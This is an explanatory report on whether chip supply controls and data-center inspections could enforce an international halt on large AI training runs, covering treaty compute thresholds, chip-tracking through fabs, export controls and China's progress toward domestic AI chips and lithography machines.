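# How long chip supply controls and data-center monitoring could hold an AI training halt

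## What a training halt has to control and how to tell whether it holds

An AI training halt is an agreement to stop training AI models using more than a set amount of computation, either for a fixed period or until the parties think it is safe to resume. Most proposals come from researchers who fear that more capable systems could escape human control, provoke wars or help people build weapons, and want time to deal with those risks. No such agreement exists. Whether one could work depends largely on whether governments can find and control the machines needed for training, and on how many years they can do so before someone secretly builds a better model than any that existed when the halt began.

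Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 model as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros). It finds that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

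A run of that size takes tens of thousands of AI chips, fast memory beside each processor, a lot of data, specialists, and a building that can draw as much power as a small city, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips are the easiest of these to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, specialists carry their knowledge with them, and power and buildings have many other uses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting with computing hardware: frontier AI requires it, large amounts of it are visible, an owner can deny it to others, inspectors can measure it, and few companies have it. Its production is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and three companies supply nearly all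 the memory.

Inspectors monitoring a training halt would count chips, not AIs. This partly answers an essay published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, which rejects the arms-control analogy and criticizes Washington and Beijing for treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The essay describes AI as a general-purpose capability and argues that the real contest is over industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Chips are among those inputs. The objection is stronger when applied to what governments would have to give up. Limits on chips demand a larger sacrifice than limits on missiles, which have one use, because the chips that could train a forbidden model also run permitted services.

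### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, has a technical governance team that wrote out a halt as a full treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose rules that depend on the size of the run:

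- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train at all, except where the treaty's technical body makes an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.
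- Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any additional training of a model from before the halt counts as post-training.

The separate ceiling deals with models that have already been released. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers have released the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) of many of them. Governments can't recall those files by treaty, but they might still prevent people from using large numbers of chips to improve the models.

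The cap of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately lower than the amount of computation used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 as of 2025, the earliest being GPT-4. The drafters give two reasons for the low cap: nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits low enough that the signatories had to scrap dozens of warships.

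Developers could not get around the cap by using lower-precision arithmetic. Chips run faster when each number takes up 8 bits instead of 16, and converting to 16-bit equivalents would count each 8-bit operation as half an operation. Under the draft's rule, however, inspectors use either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full.

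Since inspectors cannot watch every computer, the draft also requires states to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents and to house it at a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the field's standard unit of comparison. A parallel limit on total chip memory guards against training split over several places. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked by their owner to work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to be registered, as would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

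The threshold is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is roughly what a well-funded university lab owns, so hobbyists would rarely exceed it by accident. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the threshold. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and expect the threshold to be hard to enforce. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

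Existing models could keep running under these rules. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as three capacities that a government might need separately. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and colleagues accept this, and add that a model able to automate much of AI research would force governments to control inference too, because it could find better algorithms that make up for missing chips. This is already a concern in the industry. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

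A cap on computation would also not completely halt AI progress. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even under a cap below current practice, developers would be free to improve their data and algorithms, so their models would keep getting better. The MIRI draft therefore combines its computing limits with a ban on research into more efficient training. That ban is probably the draft's most contested provision, and compliance with it is certainly harder to check than a count of chips.

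### Higher caps in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set specific thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit a cluster's speed, in operations per second. The table converts those speeds into numbers of H100s at 16-bit precision.

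| Proposal | No training above | Licence or monitoring above | No cluster faster than | Licence or registration for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
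| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The thousandfold spread between 10^24 and 10^27 reflects different aims. A ban above 10^27 would have permitted Grok 4 and every model known before it, so it would limit only further growth. The speed limits strongly affect how long a run of that size would take. If a cluster achieves 40 percent of its rated speed in practice, the fastest one Aguirre would permit could complete a 10^27 run in under ten months, while the fastest under Miotti's rule would need about eight years.

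A lower cap also remains effective for longer as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a developer who stayed within a 10^24 FLOP cap would need a little over six years to match the capability that 10^27 FLOP produces today. With a 10^25 cap it would take about four years, and with a 10^27 cap the developer could match it immediately. But a low cap requires inspectors to look for far smaller clusters.

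### Three tasks for enforcers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work according to the principle that somebody must control the hardware wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement.

To control new chips, governments track each one from the factory to a monitored site. They succeed if every new chip that could contribute to a violation ends up at such a site.

*Finding hidden chips.* When the halt begins, some chips will already be in private hands at undeclared sites. The search succeeds if no undeclared site is large enough to break the rules.

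*Preventing forbidden use of known chips.* Inspectors, cameras, power meters and similar tools have to show that declared data centers are not doing any training the halt forbids. This control succeeds if no monitored site commits a violation.

The tasks depend on one another. If governments effectively control new chips, the search for hidden ones covers a fixed stock, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for only a few years. The search would have to continue indefinitely if new chips kept escaping control.

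The three jobs of tracking chip production, monitoring declared data centers and finding hidden chips also differ in what governments can do when they fail. If officials cannot track production, they can shut the factories, since there are few of them. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared data center is doing, they can cut its power. Governments have no similar fallback for chips they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because the less computation a violation needs, the smaller the site can be and the more it looks like an ordinary building. Yet they found that the eight proposals focus more on policing declared sites than on either of the other jobs.

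The analysis has limits that matter for whether a halt could hold for years. It covers specialized AI chips and leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors. It also deals only with technical feasibility and does not address how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home.

Governments would need to watch more than a handful of famous companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips belong to cloud companies, other businesses, governments and owners whom outsiders cannot always identify.

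### From chips to training runs

How hard each task is depends on how many chips a forbidden run needs, and that follows from a short calculation. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice that, 1,979 trillion, at 8-bit. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40 percent of the rated speed. A year has about 3.156 × 10^7 seconds. One H100 therefore does

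1.979 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3.156 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

Dividing a run's size by this number gives the chips needed to finish it in a year.

| Size of run | H100s for a one-year run, 8-bit | H100s for a one-year run, 16-bit | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | under 1 | under 1 | 9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 | 8 | 3 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 80 | 2.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 800 | 25 years |
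| 10^27 FLOP | 40,000 | 80,000 | 2,500 years |

The last column explains the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold. Someone with the largest unregistered cluster would need about two and a half years to reach the 10^24 cap, or five years at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues, who assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, get two years. In each case the run is possible but unattractive. Even without a treaty, developers avoid very long runs because a run that starts later can use better algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI has estimated the longest worthwhile run from those trends. A covert project would gain less by waiting because it couldn't get new chips, though it would still gain from better algorithms.

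The table also shows that an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about three months. The limit on cluster size protects the cap on new models fairly well but does almost nothing to protect the cap on improving existing ones. Scher and colleagues mention that the technical body might have to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double that time to six months. Beyond that, governments would rely on the research ban and on whistleblowers.

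10^27 FLOP is a convenient round number for the size of a frontier training run. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, treats it as the next milestone and asks whether anyone will pass it before June 2027. The figure is probably low by now. Grok 4 still held the record for training compute in September 2025, and fivefold annual growth from that point gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Developers seldom publish the true figures. The number of chips needed scales in proportion to the compute, so a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy 160,000 H100s for a year.

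The figure of 40,000 chips covers only one successful training run. A project starting from nothing would need more, because its developers also need computing time for experiments to work out what to train. But if they spread the run over two years, they could do it with half as many chips.

If a government expelled the inspectors and took over one of the largest declared data centers, other governments would have very little time to respond. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the world's largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month at 16-bit precision. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the site could reach 10^27 FLOP in under five months. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in under two weeks.

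### What counts as failure

People who argue about whether a halt would work often have different failures in mind, and the numbers above differ widely between those failures.

The mildest failure is a breach of the cap, in which someone completes one training run above 10^24 FLOP. Forty H100s, which fill five servers, can do this in a year. With millions of chips in circulation, it would be surprising if nobody ever managed it. The run would be a serious legal violation, but with 2025 algorithms it would produce a model weaker than several that anyone can already download.

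A more serious failure would be a covert project training a model as good as the best from before the halt. That would take roughly 40,000 chips for a year, a thousand times as many as the less serious case, unless better algorithms have lowered the number. The harm depends on who catches up, because a country that never had such a model would gain a lot, while one that is legally allowed to run its own frontier models would gain little from a secret copy.

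The halt exists to keep anyone from building a model that passes the frontier before people know how to make it safe, so it fails if a covert project builds one. Holding time, the measure of how long a halt lasts, is therefore the number of years from the start of the halt until a covert project *could* pass the pre-halt frontier. Because it measures capacity, holding time can run out even if everybody is complying.

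A project that catches up with the frontier may pass it soon after. If it steals a frontier model's weights, or already has them, it has caught up on the first day. It can then spend all its computing time on post-training, which can exceed the legal limit with few chips, as the table shows. Nobody knows how much post-training it would take to get clearly beyond the old frontier, so any estimate of holding time that assumes a project trains from scratch may be too long. Barnett and colleagues conclude that most plans for a halt need tight security around model weights, because governments may be unable to control the models once they spread.

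In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that stop at the same moment, one six months behind the other. If the trailing country cheats from the first day, it reaches the leader's frozen level after 12 months. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months from when it starts cheating, and after two years of compliance it needs only 5.7. The time shrinks even while both countries comply, because Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a country that cheats later has far more chips to work with.

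These figures are not estimates of how long a halt would hold, because Gan takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up from a published scenario and models a cheating country that uses its entire national program, not a hidden fraction of its chips. But any halt that lets chip stocks keep growing leaves less time each year to respond to cheating, which is a strong argument for controlling chip production as well as use.

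The danger begins when a cheating country passes the frontier, but in Gan's model that country doesn't always win the race. In one run, the trailing country cheats from the outset while the leader observes a full 36-month pause. The trailing country passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build an AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

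### A joint halt and an imposed one

Nearly everything in the MIRI draft assumes that the United States and China will both join. The two would form its executive council, station inspectors at each other's training sites and run independent intelligence efforts to check on one another. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by both could draw in or hold back almost everyone else. A narrower pause would gain little time. They estimate that an American pause on its own would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, which fits Finke's figure of a seven-month American lead. A joint pause that let the rest of the world carry on might last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

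A joint halt is politically a long way off. The United States and China agreed to discuss AI safety at the Beijing summit in May 2026, but the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit and Washington did not. Companies, meanwhile, are investing heavily in more computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion, some 2 percent of the country's economic output. The National Institute for Public Policy's essay argues that the United States also has reason to distrust China, which is behind and so benefits from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

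The alternative is a halt that some countries impose on another that refuses. This changes all three enforcement tasks. The refusing country declares nothing and admits no inspectors, so nobody can check how it uses the chips it has. Finding those chips matters less than it would in a joint halt, since a government that openly rejects the agreement has no need to hide its data centers. The enforcing countries are left to deny it new chips and chipmaking machines, and to use sanctions, sabotage or force if that fails. Barnett and colleagues describe an extreme version, a moratorium on producing any new AI chips. They think a single state could enforce it as a last resort, since chip factories are few, costly and fragile, and rivals could easily verify that the factories had stopped.

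If chip controls fail, a country that refuses to join the halt could start training soon afterward. Finke, using Epoch AI's records, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A refusing country with 40,000 chips in a warehouse could therefore have them running within a year. In a joint halt, a covert project would have to hide that many chips from inspectors, whereas an imposed halt depends on someone blocking their purchase.

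The closest real case is the American export controls on AI chips for China, which show how much an imposed limit depends on the supplier's willingness to maintain it. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* recounts that on December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced it would loosen the controls and approve sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any it had previously allowed China to buy.

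## Cutting off the supply of new chips

The H200 decision concerned finished chips, but governments can also intervene earlier in production. Making an AI chip takes months of work in several countries, and most stages depend on one to three companies whose refusal would stop production. Blocking finished chips takes effect sooner, but blocking the machines that make them leaves whoever is cut off with much more to rebuild.

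### Where production can be stopped

Production starts with lithography machines, which shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each one contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, focus the light through a layer of very pure water, and ASML has 98.7 percent of that market too. By exposing each layer several times, chipmakers can use immersion machines to make chips of the 7 nm generation, which TSMC first produced in 2018. (Chipmakers name generations in nanometers, and a smaller number means denser circuits.)

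If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, AI chip output would not fall for a long time, because chip factories, or fabs, would keep using the machines they have. Only the construction of new fabs would be disrupted.

At the next stage, fabs turn wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that a wafer takes about three months at TSMC to become a packaged chip. If governments banned starting new wafers, chips would therefore keep arriving for about three months, unless governments also stopped work on wafers already started.

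High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. It comes from separate factories, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only large producers. If all three stopped shipping it, AI chip production would end once chipmakers had used up their stock.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory into one device. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging process at a comparable scale or yield (the share of products that work). Packaging is probably the best point in the production chain for a quick stop, since logic dies can't be used for training without memory and a packaging line holds only a short queue of work.

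The last step is server assembly, in which finished chips are mounted on boards and built into racks. Contract manufacturers in many countries can do this, so no single company could stop it. The chips already work by this stage, so a government that intervenes here is policing trade more than production. Assembly plants would still be useful for recording which chip went into which server.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026, or about 1.9 million a month. Each month of delay in stopping the supply of finished chips would therefore add enough hardware for about 48 one-year training runs of 10^27 FLOP. A ban on chipmaking machines alone would not affect this supply for years.

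Chipmaking machines need constant repairs, software updates and replacement parts, mostly from the companies that built them. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) expected that an American rule covering every machine with any American content, including Dutch and Japanese machines, would immediately stop Chinese fabs from expanding. Within six months, they expected, it would leave existing fabs severely handicapped or even inoperable.

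That estimate now looks too short. A December 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, cited in a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese fabs were using second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, well enough to keep 7 nm production going. Nobody has tried a service ban that every supplier joined, so the real figure could be anywhere from six months to several years.

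### Inspectors in the fabs

In a joint halt, China and the countries that host these companies would cooperate. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, inspectors follow every AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. By default, governments block any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines to places outside the system, and they close any fab whose output inspectors cannot track.

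Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include a system to track chip production. Only three include inspections inside fabs, and only two include export controls on fab equipment.

A registry depends on an accurate count of chips at the factory. A covert project needs 40,000 H100-equivalents to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in one year, which is about 0.17 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026. If inspectors lost track of even 1 percent of that output, they would miss enough chips for almost six such runs. Counting is hard because some dies on every wafer are defective, and nobody knows beforehand how many. A dishonest fab could therefore record good dies as scrap and smuggle them out.

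Inspectors would need to number each die, watch the tests and see the rejects destroyed. They could also compare counts between stages. Anyone who diverted the dies for 10,000 Blackwell chips would also need 80,000 HBM stacks and time on a packaging line, so they could hide the diversion only if the die, HBM and packaging records all contained matching errors.

Controls that relied on paperwork alone have already failed once. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which diverted them to Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the United States had cut off from such production in 2020. According to the House Select Committee, outside researchers exposed the scheme in October 2024 after finding TSMC's work inside a Huawei AI chip. Although TSMC knew exactly how many dies it had made, it did not know where they were going. Inspectors checking for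 each die at its intended data center would have noticed that none had arrived.

Closing the production lines for AI chips would spare inspectors most of this work. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls stopping new AI chips "simple" because production depends on so few companies. That is fair as a description of the engineering, but the same fabs also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, which governments would presumably want to keep. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the fabs were making only permitted designs. The supplement considers this feasible because the two kinds of chip differ noticeably. An AI chip typically has far larger dies than a phone chip and usually carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

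### Controls in force in December 2026

No government currently has inspectors tracking AI chips through fabs. The existing controls come from the United States and its allies, apply mainly to China, and aim to slow its progress. They still show which of these stages governments can close in practice.

| Stage | Control on China in force | What China can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | United States blocks Nvidia's Blackwell generation and licenses the H200 case by case | Licensed H200s, weaker chips such as the L20, and rented chips abroad |
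| Logic dies from foreign fabs | United States has required fabs to vet Chinese designers since January 2025 | Some designs with fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| HBM | United States has restricted sales since January 2025 | Smuggled stacks |
| EUV machines | Netherlands has allowed no sales since 2019 | Second-hand parts |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands and United States restrict the advanced models and bar sales to named fabs | Older models, for fabs not on the lists |
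| Packaging tools | United States controls a few steps | Most tools for bonding and aligning dies |

The EUV ban has worked best. It covers all of China, and no EUV machine has entered the country. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, pointed out that the rules for immersion DUV machines mostly depend on who the buyer is. China used this gap to stockpile machines. Its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, and it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

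Of these controls, the H200 rule would do the least to hold a halt. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists its conditions: sellers must certify that the exports won't delay American orders, shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American customers, and the chips must pass through a US laboratory for testing. It cites an estimate that these terms would allow just under a million H200s. Beijing has reportedly approved purchases of more than 400,000. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so 400,000 of them could complete ten runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year.

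The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would close the DUV gap. It would cover immersion machines throughout China and support for machines already there, and it would give allies 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). It had not become law by the start of December. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers. They object to Washington dictating their companies' export policy, which leaves open whether they would agree to similar limits under a treaty they negotiated themselves.

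### What China can already make

China is the only real test case for how long a country cut off from all these suppliers could go without AI chips. It has the largest chip industry outside the American alliance system and has prepared for a cut-off for years.

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, produces 7 nm-class chips on imported DUV machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. SMIC's process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips, and Epoch AI expects the gap to stay about that size through 2030.

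Yields are poor as well. Defects are scattered over the wafer, so the chance that a die works falls exponentially with its area: yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the defect density and A is the die's area. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work. The effect of area on yield also explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies for its AI chips. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 mm², while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At that defect density, the yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes eight months to get from wafer to packaged Ascend chip, compared with three months for TSMC.

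Memory limits Huawei's chip production more than logic does. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. CEIAS's *Where China's AI Chip Supply Chain Stands in 2026* places it three to four years behind the world leaders. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, based on how many chips each source of memory could support. It rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, which can be used to convert the number of chips each source supports into approximate computing capacity.

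| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI uses these figures to show how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and with only Chinese HBM it could stay around 1 percent through 2028. That is the right comparison for judging a race between the American and Chinese AI industries.

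For a halt, the test is whether China can make enough chips for a forbidden training run, and it can. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would still have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents this year, enough for 12 one-year runs of 10^27 FLOP. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, the total is 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three such runs. Those 120,000 would need 16 months for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is probably closer to today's frontier.

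These numbers may overstate how useful the chips are for training, because they are based on rated speeds and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training on the 950PR would probably also be inefficient because its memory is slow. Huawei designed that chip for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, which depends less on memory speed.

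The House Select Committee gives a far lower estimate of Chinese capacity. It says China has virtually no domestic supply of HBM, and it cites a forecast by US officials that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for that year, many of them with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI's method is more transparent, and its 2026 figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's plans. But even the officials' number would not change the conclusion much, because 200,000 chips, at about 0.8 H100-equivalents per 910C, could complete four runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year.

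Output should grow quickly. Huawei will launch one version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version is arriving three quarters ahead of schedule, although Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. That would let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese memory. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, the figure for 2030 is 12 to 18 million.

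An imposed halt on China can't rely on withholding chips and memory. That would reduce the number of forbidden training runs China could carry out and make each one slower and more expensive. To stop Chinese production, suppliers would also have to disable the imported chipmaking machines by denying parts and service, which would work only until China could build replacements.

### How soon China could replace the machines

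*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* predicts that replicating the chip supply chain would likely take over a decade, even for technologically advanced countries. It presents this as a first-draft idea and gives no calculation. AI Futures Project has since calculated how long replicating lithography would take, using ASML's history as a benchmark.

The forecast uses two methods. The first takes the years the world's chip industry needed to get from early work on a technology to commercial production, and adds them to the year China began. The second finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best prototype, and adds the years ASML needed to get from that machine to commercial production. Both methods count the years until chips are produced commercially at large scale, because a machine that prints a few chips in a laboratory can still be a decade from being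 useful in a fab.

| Milestone | Method | China's starting point | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips on Chinese DUV machines | Industry history | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032 to 2038 |
| 7 nm chips on Chinese DUV machines | Closest ASML machine | 2025 | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV machines | Industry history | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038 to 2044 |
| 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV machines | Closest ASML machine | 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

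These dates support the claim that EUV would take over a decade. That estimate may be too low for a country starting from nothing, since the industry as a whole needed 23 years. For DUV, the forecast is six to twelve years from now, and China has been working on the problem since at least 2002.

The DUV dates may already be too late. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the company plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It also cites a forecast by the bank UBS that China will make such machines in high volume within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031.

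The two forecasts are compatible, because a company can build many machines before chipmakers learn to make good 7 nm chips with them. AI Futures Project thinks the most advanced Chinese DUV prototype it knew of resembled ASML's 2007 machines, which were suited to chips with much larger features. The number of machines is also a problem. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five a year with ASML's 130. Even at 20 a year, China would need nine years to replace the 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024.

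China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project, with Huawei heavily involved, had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and contains parts from older ASML machines. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. As of September 2026, TrendForce had not reported a working chip. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade.

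Another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts in October 2026. ASML's light source had to reach about 250 watts before chipmakers could use EUV in volume production. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the device is three to five years from mass production. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine.

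A target of 2028 or 2030 for the first chips is consistent with a forecast of 2037 for commercial production. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019.

Several things could help China do better than ASML did. ASML published much of what it learned, so Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, such as using xenon instead of tin as the fuel for the light source. China has hired former ASML employees, and people in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them. Hackers have broken into ASML several times. China's main state chip fund plans to spend $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography among the targets. AI may speed up the software and simulation work, and existing models would remain available for this during a training halt.

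Other obstacles could slow China's development of EUV machines. ASML developed EUV together with TSMC, which tested the machines on real wafers for years and reported problems, but Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. China's suppliers of optics and lasers have less experience than the German companies that supply ASML. Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, even for older DUV processes, so a Chinese machine might still depend on Japanese chemicals.

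For EUV, AI Futures Project can draw on the history of only one company, which was trying to make a profit. The project's standard for when the technology is ready may be too demanding for a government that wants a single forbidden model. Such a government could accept terrible yields and enormous costs, and might start using machines years before a commercial chipmaker would. A total ban on foreign machines, parts and service would therefore probably hold back Chinese production of 7 nm chips until some time between 2030 and the mid-2030s. It would keep China from matching TSMC's best chips for longer, but China can do without those if a few hundred thousand weaker ones are enough.

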